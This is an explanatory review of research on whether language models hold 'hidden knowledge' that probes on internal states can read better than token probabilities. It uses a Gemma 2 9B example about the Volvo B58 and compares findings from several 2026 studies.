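A model has hidden knowledge if a method that reads its internal states gets a clearly higher average $K$ than any method limited to its token probabilities. The example below shows Gemma 2 9B's scores for the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

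| Answer | Right? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The answer's probability is higher for the right answer in three of them, P(True) in five, and the probe's score in all eight. But the probe gives "Volvo" a score of only 0.080, so a system that rejected answers scoring below 0.5 would discard both right answers.

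The study sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. If the reference answer was missing from the samples, the researchers added it. For all three models, the probe had a higher $K$ than the best of three probability-based scores. The lead averaged 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

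Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable answer. If the samples had always included the reference answer, the probe would have reached 32.0%. Gemma had the largest lead in $K$ but gained only 1.0 point from choosing answers with the probe, while Llama gained 3.3. Ranking more pairs of answers correctly improves accuracy only if the model has sampled a right answer and the probe ranks it above every wrong one.

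The probe was also trained on labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions, while the three probability-based scores used no labels. The comparison shows that the probe ranks answers better than the model's own probabilities do. It doesn't include a text classifier trained on the same labels or a probe on another model's states, and either might do just as well.

Some apparently hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. But the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" was also larger for valid conclusions, and using that gap alone gave an AUROC of 0.887. Changing how large the gap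 had to be for a "yes" answer raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the AUROC was 0.989 with the probe and 0.980 with the gap.

A badly placed cut-off can't explain the result in *Inside-Out*, because $K$ depends only on the order of the answers. But such a cut-off can greatly exaggerate the model's hidden knowledge when a probe is compared with the model's yes-or-no replies. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten visible features, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness better than hidden states did for a 4-billion-parameter model (0.947 against 0.818). The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader could recognize from the text alone.

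Part of an answer can also be readable even when the model can't produce the rest. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) studied questions where the model's preferred first token (a word or word piece) was not the one that begins the right answer. In many of these failures, the right first token still outscored up to eight alternatives of the same kind in the middle layers. The researchers then raised the final layer's support for that token to the level typical of successful answers. In most of the models, this recovered the first token in the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

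### Which findings are compatible

Xiao et al. and Ashuach et al. agree that self-prediction has no consistent advantage on ordinary test sets. Its small lead on disagreements fits that result, because those questions make up only about a fifth of the factual data. A recall signal would also explain why the lead appears on facts and not on mathematics. A model's internal states can contain private information about whether it has retrieved a fact, even if that information doesn't show that the fact is true.

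The evidence for hidden knowledge doesn't rule out that other models could judge a model's answers well, since they may have the same information. For example, Gemma's answers don't reflect what the probe finds about the Volvo B58, but another model that knows about buses could rank the same six answers correctly.

The findings of Cheang and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of *Inside-Out*. "BMW" looks like an error caused by a strong association, yet the probe ranked it below both right answers. But Cheang and colleagues compare answers to different questions, and the association between B58 and BMW may be as strong as the one behind some unrelated true answer. *Inside-Out* compares answers to the same question, so "Volvo Buses" only has to score higher than "BMW". Both results can therefore be right, but they don't support the broader claims that hidden states contain no information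 about truth or that a model fully knows an answer it never gives.

A direct test would use the errors that Cheang and colleagues classed as associated. One probe would rank the right and wrong answers to the same question, such as Honolulu and Chicago, from the model's own hidden states, and a second would rank the same pairs from another model's hidden states. If only the first probe succeeded, that would be good evidence that the model has private information about which answer is true.
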